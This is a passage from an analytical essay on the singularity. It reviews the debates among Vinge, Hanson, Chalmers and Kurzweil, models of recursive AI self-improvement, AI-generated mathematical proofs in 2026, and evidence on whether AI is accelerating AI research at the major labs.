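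Vinge recalled suggesting that after a singularity any goal would be attainable if humans could state it and measure success objectively. He now agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that nobody could attain, but he maintained that extreme successes were possible.

When Nielsen wrote, hardly any of the major questions in complexity theory, the study of how much work problems require, had answers. He expected the answers to show more of what an advanced AI could and could not do. AI systems have since supplied some of them. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) describes how OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. The school method of multiplying two square grids of numbers with n rows takes about n³ steps, and the proof shows that the best possible method takes about n^2.25.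 Ignoring constant factors, that is 3 × 10^13 steps for a grid with a million rows, compared with 10^18 for the school method. Doubling the number of rows multiplies the work of the best possible method by about 4.8, and no program designer, however intelligent, can lower that growth rate.

A day earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of another limit, which Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The permanent is a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers by adding up certain products, and the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

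Nielsen conceded that constraints of this kind were "arguably not so interesting", because they rule out some futures but leave a vast range open. He was unsure whether anyone could say much about social, political and economic institutions after dominant AI arrives, since such forecasts are already hard to make for existing societies.

### Whether people could follow a greater mind

Hanson objected to Vinge's goldfish comparison because it assumes that minds can be ranked on a single scale and that each can understand nothing about those far above it. He thought that theories of language, logic and computation suggested a sharp division between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and much more restricted ones. Goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can think abstractly, so they should be able to understand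 a good deal about minds that surpass theirs.

Hanson added that even some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if someone explained it in enough detail. Vinge probably meant something stronger by "understand". Hanson's other example is more persuasive. Groups of people already understand things that no single member does, and manage systems too complex for any one person, so the limits of an individual's memory and attention do not determine what humanity can understand.

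Vinge described a wall beyond which forecasts fail, while Hanson thought our vision "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual." If Hanson is right, forecasts get worse with distance, so the first year after greater minds appear should be easier to forecast than the fiftieth, whereas Vinge's wall would block forecasts of both.

Vinge partly agreed with Hanson. Over the previous five or ten years, he had come to find it more plausible that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind would be no greater than a human intellect. A huge number of unconscious processes would sift information and pass the results to it, much as intuition does in people. The creature would be a lot like a human with extraordinarily good hunches, which Vinge called "fairly imaginable."

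Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen, thought companies were already such minds. Sullivan wrote in the open discussion that people say no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, and that a chief executive with an ordinary human mind makes decisions that rest on a superhuman amount of earlier work. Outsiders can still forecast some of what Boeing will do without understanding the engineering.

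Sullivan's symposium comment went further than Hanson's. His "very vague thesis" was that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings can comprehend the same range of things. A universal computer can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory, and a patient person with pencil and paper can act as one by following instructions step by step. Sullivan compared the gap between a human and a superhuman mind to that between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes. He saw no reason to believe that a superhuman mind would differ from ours in kind, the way any computer differs from a wristwatch.

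The condition "enough time and memory" is demanding. A person performing one step per second would need more than 30,000 years to reproduce one second of work by a computer that performs a trillion steps per second. A person can also carry out steps without understanding them. A clerk could work through a chess program's instructions by hand and arrive at a grandmaster's move without knowing why it was good.

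A reply in the July thread used quantum computers to illustrate the point about resources. Simulating a few hundred quantum bits on an ordinary computer may take more resources than the observed universe contains. A full description of 300 quantum bits needs about 10^90 numbers, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. Nielsen suggested that such a machine might be incomprehensible in the sense that no ordinary computer could simulate it. Hanson asked whether that sense mattered for a singularity beyond which nobody can see, and Nielsen said he didn't think so. Physicists can explain how such a computer works and name problems it would be good at, even though they can't simulate it.

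In his reply to Sullivan, Vinge distanced himself from some of the more extravagant claims others had made for superhuman minds. He did not expect such minds to discover why anything exists at all or to compute effectively with infinite numbers, though these feats no longer seemed starkly impossible to him.

The programmer Hal Finney (1998) accepted the comparison with lower animals but concluded that we might still predict simple things about posthumans without coming close to understanding their thoughts. Insects probably have no understanding in the human sense, yet their built-in model of the world works on people to some extent. A butterfly treats a human being as a large animal to avoid, which is often correct, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived successfully alongside people for a very long time.

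His analogy offers only limited comfort. Insects evolved their useful instincts over a great many generations of encounters with larger animals, but no human has yet met a posthuman. An ant also cannot foresee the human actions that matter most to it, such as laying poison or paving over the nest.

### "We cannot predict" as a way to end inquiry

Some critics also worried about how belief in unpredictability affects people. Sandberg, whom Broderick quoted in his comment, complained that many discussions stopped as soon as someone said that nobody could predict anything about the world after a singularity. He compared this to religious believers ending a discussion by appealing to the will of God, and thought it encouraged a feeling of helplessness. Hanson reported that Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked people for attempting any analysis, and asked Vinge to rebuke the admirers.

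Bostrom argued that if strong unpredictability is true, nobody can anticipate how present actions would affect the world after a singularity, so nobody has any reason to try to make the singularity go well. Suppose a laboratory could delay its first superintelligence by a year to test it. The delay makes sense only if the laboratory expects testing to improve the odds of a good result, and if strong unpredictability is true, it has no basis for expecting that.

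This argument is about the consequences of a belief and can't show that the belief is false. The future might be beyond anyone's influence. Eugene Leitl, one of the people Hanson had invited, warned of the opposite danger, that forecasts across decades of dramatic growth create a "mirage" in which people think they can plan their strategies sensibly. Someone who trusts a bad forecast may well do worse than someone who has none and keeps several options open.

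Vinge's practice was closer to Leitl's advice than to Bostrom's. He preferred to write several scenarios that contradicted one another and then look for early symptoms of each. He would take it as a sign that a singularity was coming if programmers began to build very large systems with biological, less predictable methods, and as a sign that it was not if they continued to rely on conventional software engineering. Porter proposed a more systematic version, a grid with one axis for each assumption on which scenarios differ. Five yes-or-no assumptions would give 32 cells, and each empty cell would be a scenario that nobody had yet thought through.

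Vinge never gave the rebuke Hanson wanted. He answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans despite his intuition that they were unknowable. He added that in a soft takeoff, where ability takes many years to rise from roughly human level to far beyond it, such speculation would be "a matter of life and death." Here he comes close to conceding Bostrom's point, because speculation can save lives only if it has some chance of being right.

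### What Vinge conceded and what he kept

In his replies, Vinge committed only to weak unpredictability. He still thought it very credible that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He gave up defending the strong version in argument, though he wrote that his intuition still favoured it.

Vinge held to his hunch during the open discussion, where he explained why he preferred the word "singularity" to "horizon". A horizon sounded to him like past technological changes, which flexible human minds had absorbed, whereas the coming change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee or a goldfish and a person. He also compared it to an embryo growing into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but so much has changed that the description seems wrong. Brand's *Non-Singularity scenarios* summarises a later talk in which Vinge again described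 the far side of a singularity as unknowable.

A single useful forecast is enough to refute strong unpredictability, and Nielsen supplied several in the symposium. Clemmensen's narrower version, which exempts physical law, is harder to refute because any forecast of a superintelligence's choices has to assume something about its aims. But nobody in the discussion gave a good reason to think that all such assumptions are equally likely to be true, and the makers' intentions are at least some evidence of what those aims would be.

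Weak unpredictability withstands criticism, partly because it claims so little. Hanson found it hard to object to, and shifted the argument to how soon and how fast the change would come. Ten days into the discussion he gave up, writing that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans." The complaint is fair, because forecasters can't decide which predictions to drop if they know only that progress will be less understandable, and not how much less.

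### The AI proofs of 2026 as a test of comprehension

Hanson and Sullivan expected that people could follow a more capable mind's ideas, given enough time and explanation. Nobody could test this in 1998, but a partial test came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 372 AI-produced mathematical results. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, the conjecture that, in effect, many optimisation problems are very hard to solve even approximately. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far.

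Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years towards a proof of the conjecture. She read OpenAI's paper on the evening of its release and found it so badly written that nobody could follow it without help from AI. When she asked an AI model about the properties of one component, it pieced the answer together from statements scattered across the paper. The central construction was a new kind of code, built recursively and unlike the ones specialists normally use. She called it "some alien craziness" but thought there was a lot to learn "from the aliens," and she suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

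Some of Moshkovitz's difficulty came from bad writing, which is no sign of a mind beyond human understanding. The strangeness of the construction is more relevant to Vinge's claim, but within one evening she could name the kind of object the proof used and explain how it differed from the familiar ones. In Vinge's comparison, she is much closer to Mark Twain than to the goldfish.

People can also be sure of a result well before they understand it. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture related to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof has a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. According to Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Lean version has 17.4 million lines. Someone reading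 one line per second nonstop would need 201 days. The length exaggerates the difficulty of the ideas, because formal proofs spell out many small steps that mathematicians leave to the reader, but nobody is likely to learn the proof by reading the code.

Aaronson's posts also record what specialists had expected some of the answers to be. One of the problems was a conjecture he made with Andris Ambainis in 2009, that quantum computers have no large advantage on a certain class of problems with random inputs. Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that AI has now proved it.

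| Problem | What specialists expected | What AI proved |
|---|---|---|
| Whether randomness helps computers with very little memory | No, with hardly any doubt | It does not |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Mostly that it was true | True |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Opinions differed | True |
| Whether a suitable classical aid lets a quantum computer perform any quantum operation efficiently | Mostly no | Yes |
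| Exponent of matrix multiplication | Many were very confident of 2 | 9/4 |

Aaronson chose these problems because they interested him, so they don't give a reliable success rate, but they do show that people have correctly predicted results with no idea how anyone would prove them. As in chess, the result was easier to foresee than the moves. However, whether a conjecture is true doesn't depend on what the prover wants, so correct guesses about mathematics are weak evidence that people could guess a superintelligence's aims.

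Mathematicians disagree about how serious the gap in understanding is. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medallists issued a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), which accepts that AI can solve major open problems but regards solving problems as a stand-in for the real goal of understanding. After a discovery, mathematicians normally spend years presenting, discussing and simplifying the argument until students can learn it, and some ideas take centuries to become widely used tools. The medallists complain that companies announce results too fast for this work to be done properly. They don't claim that the ideas are beyond human understanding, and they want mathematicians to have time to develop them.

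Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, thinks the objections will become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he argues that the meaning of understanding has changed before. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb, which is a real example of Hanson's point about groups of people. Nguyen says interpreting an AI proof may take "a village of mathematicians", and he doesn't necessarily see that as a fault.

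So far the proofs fit weak unpredictability well. People can apparently follow the new mathematics, but more slowly than AI produces it. A team that needed three months to understand each of the 372 results released on 6 October would take 93 years to get through them all.

These results are much weaker evidence about minds far beyond today's systems. Today's systems learned from human writing and worked on problems that people had posed, in notation that people had designed, so their results are unusually easy for people to follow. A mind that chose its own questions and invented its own concepts would be a harder test. The gap in ability was also small by the standards of Vinge's comparison. As rumours of the Unique Games proof spread, three computer scientists hurried out a milestone result of their own, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026).

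## The AI variant: machines that improve machines

The argument behind the AI variant predates Vinge's use of the word "singularity" and comes from I. J. Good, a statistician from Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later authors often omit this condition when they quote the passage.

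At most, this reasoning shows that each machine could build a better one. The result could be an explosion or a series of ever smaller improvements, depending on how much better each machine is than the last and how long it takes to build. Most of the later debate is about these two quantities.

### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, laid the argument out in premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false:

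1. There will be AI of human level before long.
2. If there is AI of human level, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.
4. There will therefore be superintelligence before too long.

Here, "before long" means within centuries and "soon" within decades. Chalmers counts a mind as superintelligent if it is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Every premise includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their ability to create other intelligent beings, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest.

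Chalmers gives two reasons to accept the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine whose parts obey physical laws, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that engineers, who have foresight, could do it faster. Some philosophers object that a machine that perfectly imitated human behaviour might still lack a mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence only by what a system does, since a machine that behaves superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it is conscious.

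Whether the second premise is true depends on the method that first produces human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Copying a brain into software is not clearly extendible either, because a more accurate copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or give it more training. The leading AI systems of 2026 come from machine learning, so the premise seems more likely to be true now than it did in 2010.

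The third premise contains Good's idea. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than they are, that machine builds one 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and so on. Forty-nine such steps multiply intelligence by more than 100. This works only if increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. If a 10 percent gain instead allows only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, the improvements never stop but their total never exceeds about 21 percent.

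Chalmers considered such diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but thought the proportionality thesis had some plausibility. Even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. Turing helped to invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing of importance. This example gives the thesis some support, but Turing was also working before anyone had made the easiest discoveries about computing. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 27 people who commented on the paper for a journal's special issue focused on the thesis.

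There is also no agreed scale of intelligence. Gains that are proportionate on one scale are almost certainly not proportionate on some other, perhaps logarithmic, scale. Chalmers therefore offers a version of the argument without the word "intelligence". It needs one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a second that people care about and that rises with the first, such as scientific reasoning. Programming ability could then explode while abilities only loosely connected with it, such as wisdom, improved much less.

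Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was that people or machines would choose not to continue. He discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, who agreed that the United States would not try to prevent such AI, because a foreign power would then probably build it first. Vinge feared the same kind of rivalry. He imagined two states racing for superintelligence and spying on each other with ever better technology until, in the final few hours, both took very big risks.

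### The speed explosion

Faster computers could produce a similar loop without any improvement in the quality of thought. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published the idea in 1985, and Yudkowsky gave a short version in 1996. Suppose that computer speed doubles after every two years of work by the designers. While the designers are human, each doubling takes two calendar years. Once they are programs running on the computers they design, every doubling also doubles the speed at which they work. The first doubling still takes two years, but the next takes one year, the next six months and the next three:

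2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4 years

Speed would therefore become infinite after four years. After twenty doublings, the designers would be about a million times faster, with two minutes of the four years left, and they would have to finish the next generation of computers in one minute.

The sum is correct, but it assumes that all the work speeds up along with the designers. Suppose that design takes 18 months of the original two years, and that making and testing the chips takes the other six months however fast the designers think. The first doubling still takes two years, but the second takes 15 months and the third ten and a half, and the intervals shrink towards six months instead of zero. Speed reaches about a thousand times its starting value after eight years and is finite at every date. One step of fixed length is therefore enough to turn the speed explosion into exponential growth,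 with a doubling time that approaches a quarter of the original two years.

Solomonoff also modelled how spending on AI affects the timing of the explosion. In his model, which Sandberg describes in his survey, AI programs join human computer scientists in a single research community, and the larger this community is, the faster computing gets cheaper. The model starts with a machine of nearly human problem-solving ability, when the computing power a dollar buys is doubling every four years. With 1 unit of spending on AI, the model reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth as much it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21, which is less than five times as long.

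### Returns to research

Solomonoff's model assumes that research does not get harder as easy discoveries run out. Many recent models represent this difficulty with a number called r. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains r as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the effort that goes into AI research. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a model needs less computation to reach the same ability. If r is 2, efficiency doubles twice when research effort doubles once. If r is 0.5, effort must double twice for efficiency to double once.

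While people do the research, r measures how much progress they get from their work. If AI does all the research and the stock of computers is fixed, more efficient software also means more research, so each gain helps to produce the next. The table shows what then happens if the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| r | Successive doublings take (months) | Efficiency after five years |
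|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, … | Infinite after about 20 months |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, … | 1,024 times the start |
| 0.5 | 6, 12, 24, 48, … | 11 times the start |

The model is a case of Sandberg's equation X′ = gX^φ, where X is the total research done so far and φ = r, so it produces an explosion only if r is above 1.

It might take an observer a long time to tell which kind of growth is under way. Sandberg gives two formulas that differ only in whether a logarithm is squared. In this table, both start at 1 and time is in arbitrary units.

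| Time | X′ = (1 + log X)X | X′ = (1 + log² X)X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 1.5 | 33 | 1.3 million |
| 1.6 | 52 | Infinite since 1.57 |

The quantity that stays finite is slightly larger for about 70 percent of the time before the other becomes infinite. Someone who had only the early data would probably guess wrong about which one becomes infinite.

Change can also be fast without an explosion. Sandberg describes an economic model by Hanson in which machines can do the work of people. Annual growth becomes at least ten times faster and the economy doubles in months, even though growth does not speed up technology in the model. One reason is that factories can make machines to meet demand, while people take many years to grow up. In Yudkowsky's simplest sketch, machine intelligence starts far below ours and improves at a steady rate, and people notice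 little until it passes quickly through the narrow range between a dull human and a brilliant one. Vinge similarly said that computers would be as smart as humans "only briefly."

### Objections about speed

In the 1998 symposium, Hanson questioned the loop itself, in which an engineer redesigns itself to be 1 percent smarter and then does so again, faster each time. This assumes that every 1 percent is equally hard to gain. Hanson expected engineers to make the easiest improvements first, just as schools teach the most valuable concepts first. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but the rise did not accelerate. Computers also made chip designers far more capable, yet Moore's law kept its old pace because chips became harder to design.

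In a later message to the mailing list, Hanson called timing the central issue. Most people accept that our descendants might become unimaginably different over a billion years, but Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors behind it run faster, and objected that history doesn't fit this. Progress sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster, and economic growth hardly changed during the last century although computers became enormously faster.

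These examples show that research gets harder and that processor speed alone doesn't determine progress. But in every case people still did the thinking, and better chips did not create more chip designers, so the examples don't show what would happen if machines replaced the researchers. The long acceleration before the twentieth century came partly from growth in population and knowledge. AI could increase the number of researchers much faster than births can, because developers can copy a trained program.

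Max More, another participant, was sure that human-level AI would come, but expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He argued that a very fast thinker would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations. Businesses, he pointed out, used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. This objection is stronger against claims that the world will change within days or weeks than against rapid progress in software, where an experiment may need only computer time.

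The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made the remark about a "resistive term" quoted in the opening section. He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches, power failures and the hostility of everyone left behind would interrupt any group that got ahead. Vinge replied that some barriers that seem immovable might turn out to be misconceptions, and that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

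Critics often use the S-curve to make the point about resistance. Growth that looks exponential usually slows as it approaches a limit, as when bacteria run out of food. Sandberg's version is the logistic equation X′ = c(K − X)X, where X is knowledge, K is everything there is to know and c is a constant. Growth is nearly exponential at first, then slows because the remaining discoveries are harder to find.

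An S-curve rules out infinite growth, which hardly anyone expects, but gives little indication of how far growth will go. At 1 percent of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99 percent of its original value, so early data barely reveal where the ceiling is. If the ceiling were a million times the human level, people would see more than 15 doublings before growth slowed much. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to an upper limit on intelligence. Physical limits on storing information are also far off. Sandberg puts the limit for an object of one kilogram and about a metre in size at roughly 10^43 bits.

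Vinge still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. He also invented a reason why the transition might never happen, which he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware performance. If a thousandfold improvement in hardware raised software by one step, a millionfold improvement would raise it by only two. He suggested that historians in 2050 might use something like this to explain why the singularity had obviously never been possible, but he did not claim that it was true.

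### Evidence from AI companies

For decades both sides had to argue from schools, factories and economic history. AI companies now use AI in their own research, so some direct evidence exists. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the AI model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's merged code as of May 2026. The article compares Claude with employees, who start with tasks specified by others and, at the most senior levels, decide which problems are worth working on. A system that could design its own successor would also have to make those senior-level decisions.

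When AI writes a large share of the code, research doesn't necessarily speed up by the same amount. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding and half on other work that code can't replace. Even if coding became instant, they could at most double their output. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has studied what a rise in code output implies for research speed, though some colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. One participant in the discussion of his analysis reported testing more product ideas than before but finding good ones about as often.

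Asking staff how much AI helps them has not settled the matter. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a February risk report from Anthropic that drew on a staff survey, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. METR also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially well before automating all of it.

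METR then investigated the company directly and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

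Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, where the speedup is plausibly due to AI automating the work. The company stated in its stock-market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read the METR assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but gave this as a personal opinion, without having seen the unredacted text. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

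It compounds if and only if r exceeds 1. If AI doubles the speed of research and the speed then stays at that level, the company makes two years of progress every year, but no explosion follows. Hanson drew this distinction in 1998, arguing that a single improvement in thinking gives the economy a single jump without raising its growth rate afterward.

Data on the models themselves also show a recent acceleration. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on code from the company's own programs. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. We cannot tell from the fall alone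 how much of it came from AI doing research, because more computing power or better data could also lower the loss.

Estimates of acceleration can also depend heavily on where the analyst places the change in pace. Anthropic fitted trends to its models' scores on an index that combines many tests. If the trend bends at Claude Opus 4.5, the pace rises 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it bends at the next model, Opus 4.6, the pace rises 4.3-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year.

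In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview that The News International reported in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both statements can be true if research is getting harder, because AI may be supplying much of the extra effort needed just to keep progress at its old rate, as better computers did for chip designers in Hanson's example.

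### Could software improve itself without more computers?

If better software were enough to cause an intelligence explosion, it would be hard to slow down, because it would not have to wait years for new factories and power stations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. A shortage of computing power could therefore limit a company's progress however many AI researchers it had.

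Epoch AI's *AI software progress* also includes better data and training techniques in "algorithmic progress", along with better algorithms. To separate these sources, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained combinations of the published model designs and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale they tested, better data made training 12 times more efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If this pattern holds for the largest models, an AI researcher would gain more from finding or creating good data than from inventing new designs.

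Their largest training runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 in Kaplan's figure, and some improvements work well only in large models. In an example with invented numbers, Davidson supposes that a design that activates only part of a model at a time might make a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times more efficient and one of 10^25 operations four times more efficient. Small experiments would then understate the value of such designs.

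The same effect can make r look too high. Companies have usually applied new improvements to larger models, so part of the apparent gain came from the extra computing power. During an explosion driven by software alone, computing power would hardly grow. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations that would have needed 10^26 with the previous year's methods, a gain of 3.3 times. At the previous year's scale of 10^25 operations, the new methods are only 2.5 times better. Because r compares growth rates, the correction lowers it by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 therefore falls to 0.9, which changes the prediction from an explosion to a slowdown.

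Davidson nevertheless thinks the real bias is small. He guesses that companies compare methods every few months, so computing power has little time to grow between comparisons. The companies hold the evidence that would test this guess, and Davidson asks them to publish it. Anthropic has begun to release some related figures, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee it and how the company divides its computing power.

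Even a software explosion might change the wider world slowly. In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously but do not assume that it will lead to superintelligence. Their position resembles More's in 1998. Unlike Vinge's account, it distinguishes how fast AI improves from how fast society changes because of it.

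### The date, the speed and the result

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The essay also predicted what AI would probably be able to do in 2026 and 2027, so he was evidently using a black hole's event horizon to mean a point of no return rather than a limit on prediction.

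The intelligence-explosion argument doesn't contain a date. Chalmers's premises allow centuries for the first step, and any narrower estimate has to come from evidence about hardware, software or the brain. The date should become easier to forecast as it approaches, because people can watch machines take over AI research task by task.

The speed is much harder to predict, because it depends on whether r is above or below 1, and the plausible values may lie on both sides. Suppose again that the first doubling after full automation takes six months. After one year, software is about four times as efficient as at the start, whether r is 1.2 or 0.9. After 55 months, the model gives infinite efficiency if r is 1.2, but only about 140 times the starting value if r is 0.9. Only very accurate measurements from the first year could distinguish the two cases, and anyone who waited for clearer data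 would have less time to act on it.

Physics limits what the final machines can do, but their goals depend on the whole chain of designers. Chalmers expected that the values of early systems might constrain those of their successors, so people could influence the final machines by choosing the values of the first ones. That influence could weaken over the generations. If each generation had a 99 percent chance of passing on its makers' goals intact, the goals would survive all 49 steps in the earlier example only about 61 percent of the time.

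Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, as the leading AI systems of 2026 do, and thought that people would probably build it in their own image. But he expected machines to design all the later ones, and he declined to predict how, writing, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

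## The transhuman variant: people made more intelligent

Good's argument requires a mind that can design a better mind, and the first such designer could be human. In the transhuman variant, people raise their own intelligence and use the gain to find further improvements. The proposed methods range from choosing embryos to connecting brains to computers, and they differ greatly in how quickly one improvement could lead to the next.

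### Vinge's case for amplification

In 1993 Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence was very likely a much easier way to create superhuman minds than AI alone. He argued that an AI designer has to work out what human intelligence consists of and then build all of it, while someone who adds to a human mind starts with the hardest problems already solved. He also thought that amplification was already under way, because every improvement in finding or sharing information adds something to natural intelligence, but that most of its developers hadn't noticed. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test of the time.

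The AI systems of 2026 weaken this argument, because their developers trained them without first working out what human intelligence is. A working design can also be hard to extend. The brain has no documentation and no built-in connectors for new parts, and surgeons can't switch it off while they modify it.

Vinge recommended letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Kasparov played a match of this kind in 1998, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won an open tournament that included grandmasters with their own computers. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing. Working with a computer therefore makes a person more capable only while the person still has something to contribute. Mathematics may be at an earlier stage. Dana Moshkovitz needed an AI model's help to follow OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but she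 judged for herself what was new in it.

In a September 1998 message to the Extropians' list, Vinge agreed that intelligence amplification might be slow to develop, but thought it might be explosive once it happened. He wrote that it could also "sneak up on us" out of research that seemed irrelevant to the public. He still thought two other outcomes were more likely. One was a very fast takeoff from computing spread across many small devices, and the other was no singularity at all, because people would fail to manage the complexity of their software.

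### Kurzweil's merger of brains and computers

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, expects people and AI to become one system. He argues that biological intelligence has an effectively fixed capacity. A brain has room for about a hundred trillion connections, and its basic operations are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. He expects the power of machine intelligence inside the brain to at least double every year, so the machine part would eventually do most of a person's thinking.

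In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil predicts that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain most involved in abstract thought, to "virtual neurons" running on remote computers. He expects the machine part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by then, and people to have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045. PC Gamer quotes him as saying that the connection will be made by nanobots, robots the size of molecules, that enter the brain through its capillaries, though nobody has built a nanobot that can do this.

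Kurzweil also writes that the computing power a given sum buys doubles about every sixteen months. If the machine part had 5,000 times the brain's capacity in 2032, it would have about 4 million times by 2045 at this rate. If it reached 5,000 times only in 2038, the figure for 2045 would be about 190,000. A six-year delay in one invention would therefore change the forecast by a factor of more than twenty. In its review of the book, Nautilus similarly criticizes Kurzweil for seeming to expect progress in a straight line, although the history of technology is full of diversions and dead ends.

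More capacity may not bring more intelligence. Alexander Chislenko, who took part in the 1998 symposium, wrote that if people could model the intelligence of a small insect and then got computers a million times faster, with a million times the memory, the result would be "a lot of very fast insects" unless they also had better designs.

The biological part also limits a person's speed if it has to take part in the thinking. If a tenth of the work in solving a problem must pass through ordinary neurons, even an infinitely fast machine part could make the person at most ten times faster. If the brain supplies only the aims and leaves the work to the machine, the limit disappears, but the result is hard to distinguish from an AI with a human owner. Kurzweil answers that AI connected to the brain will extend people rather than compete with them. That may be true of the people who have it, but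 a rival could run the same software without a brain attached and avoid the delay.

### Choosing embryos

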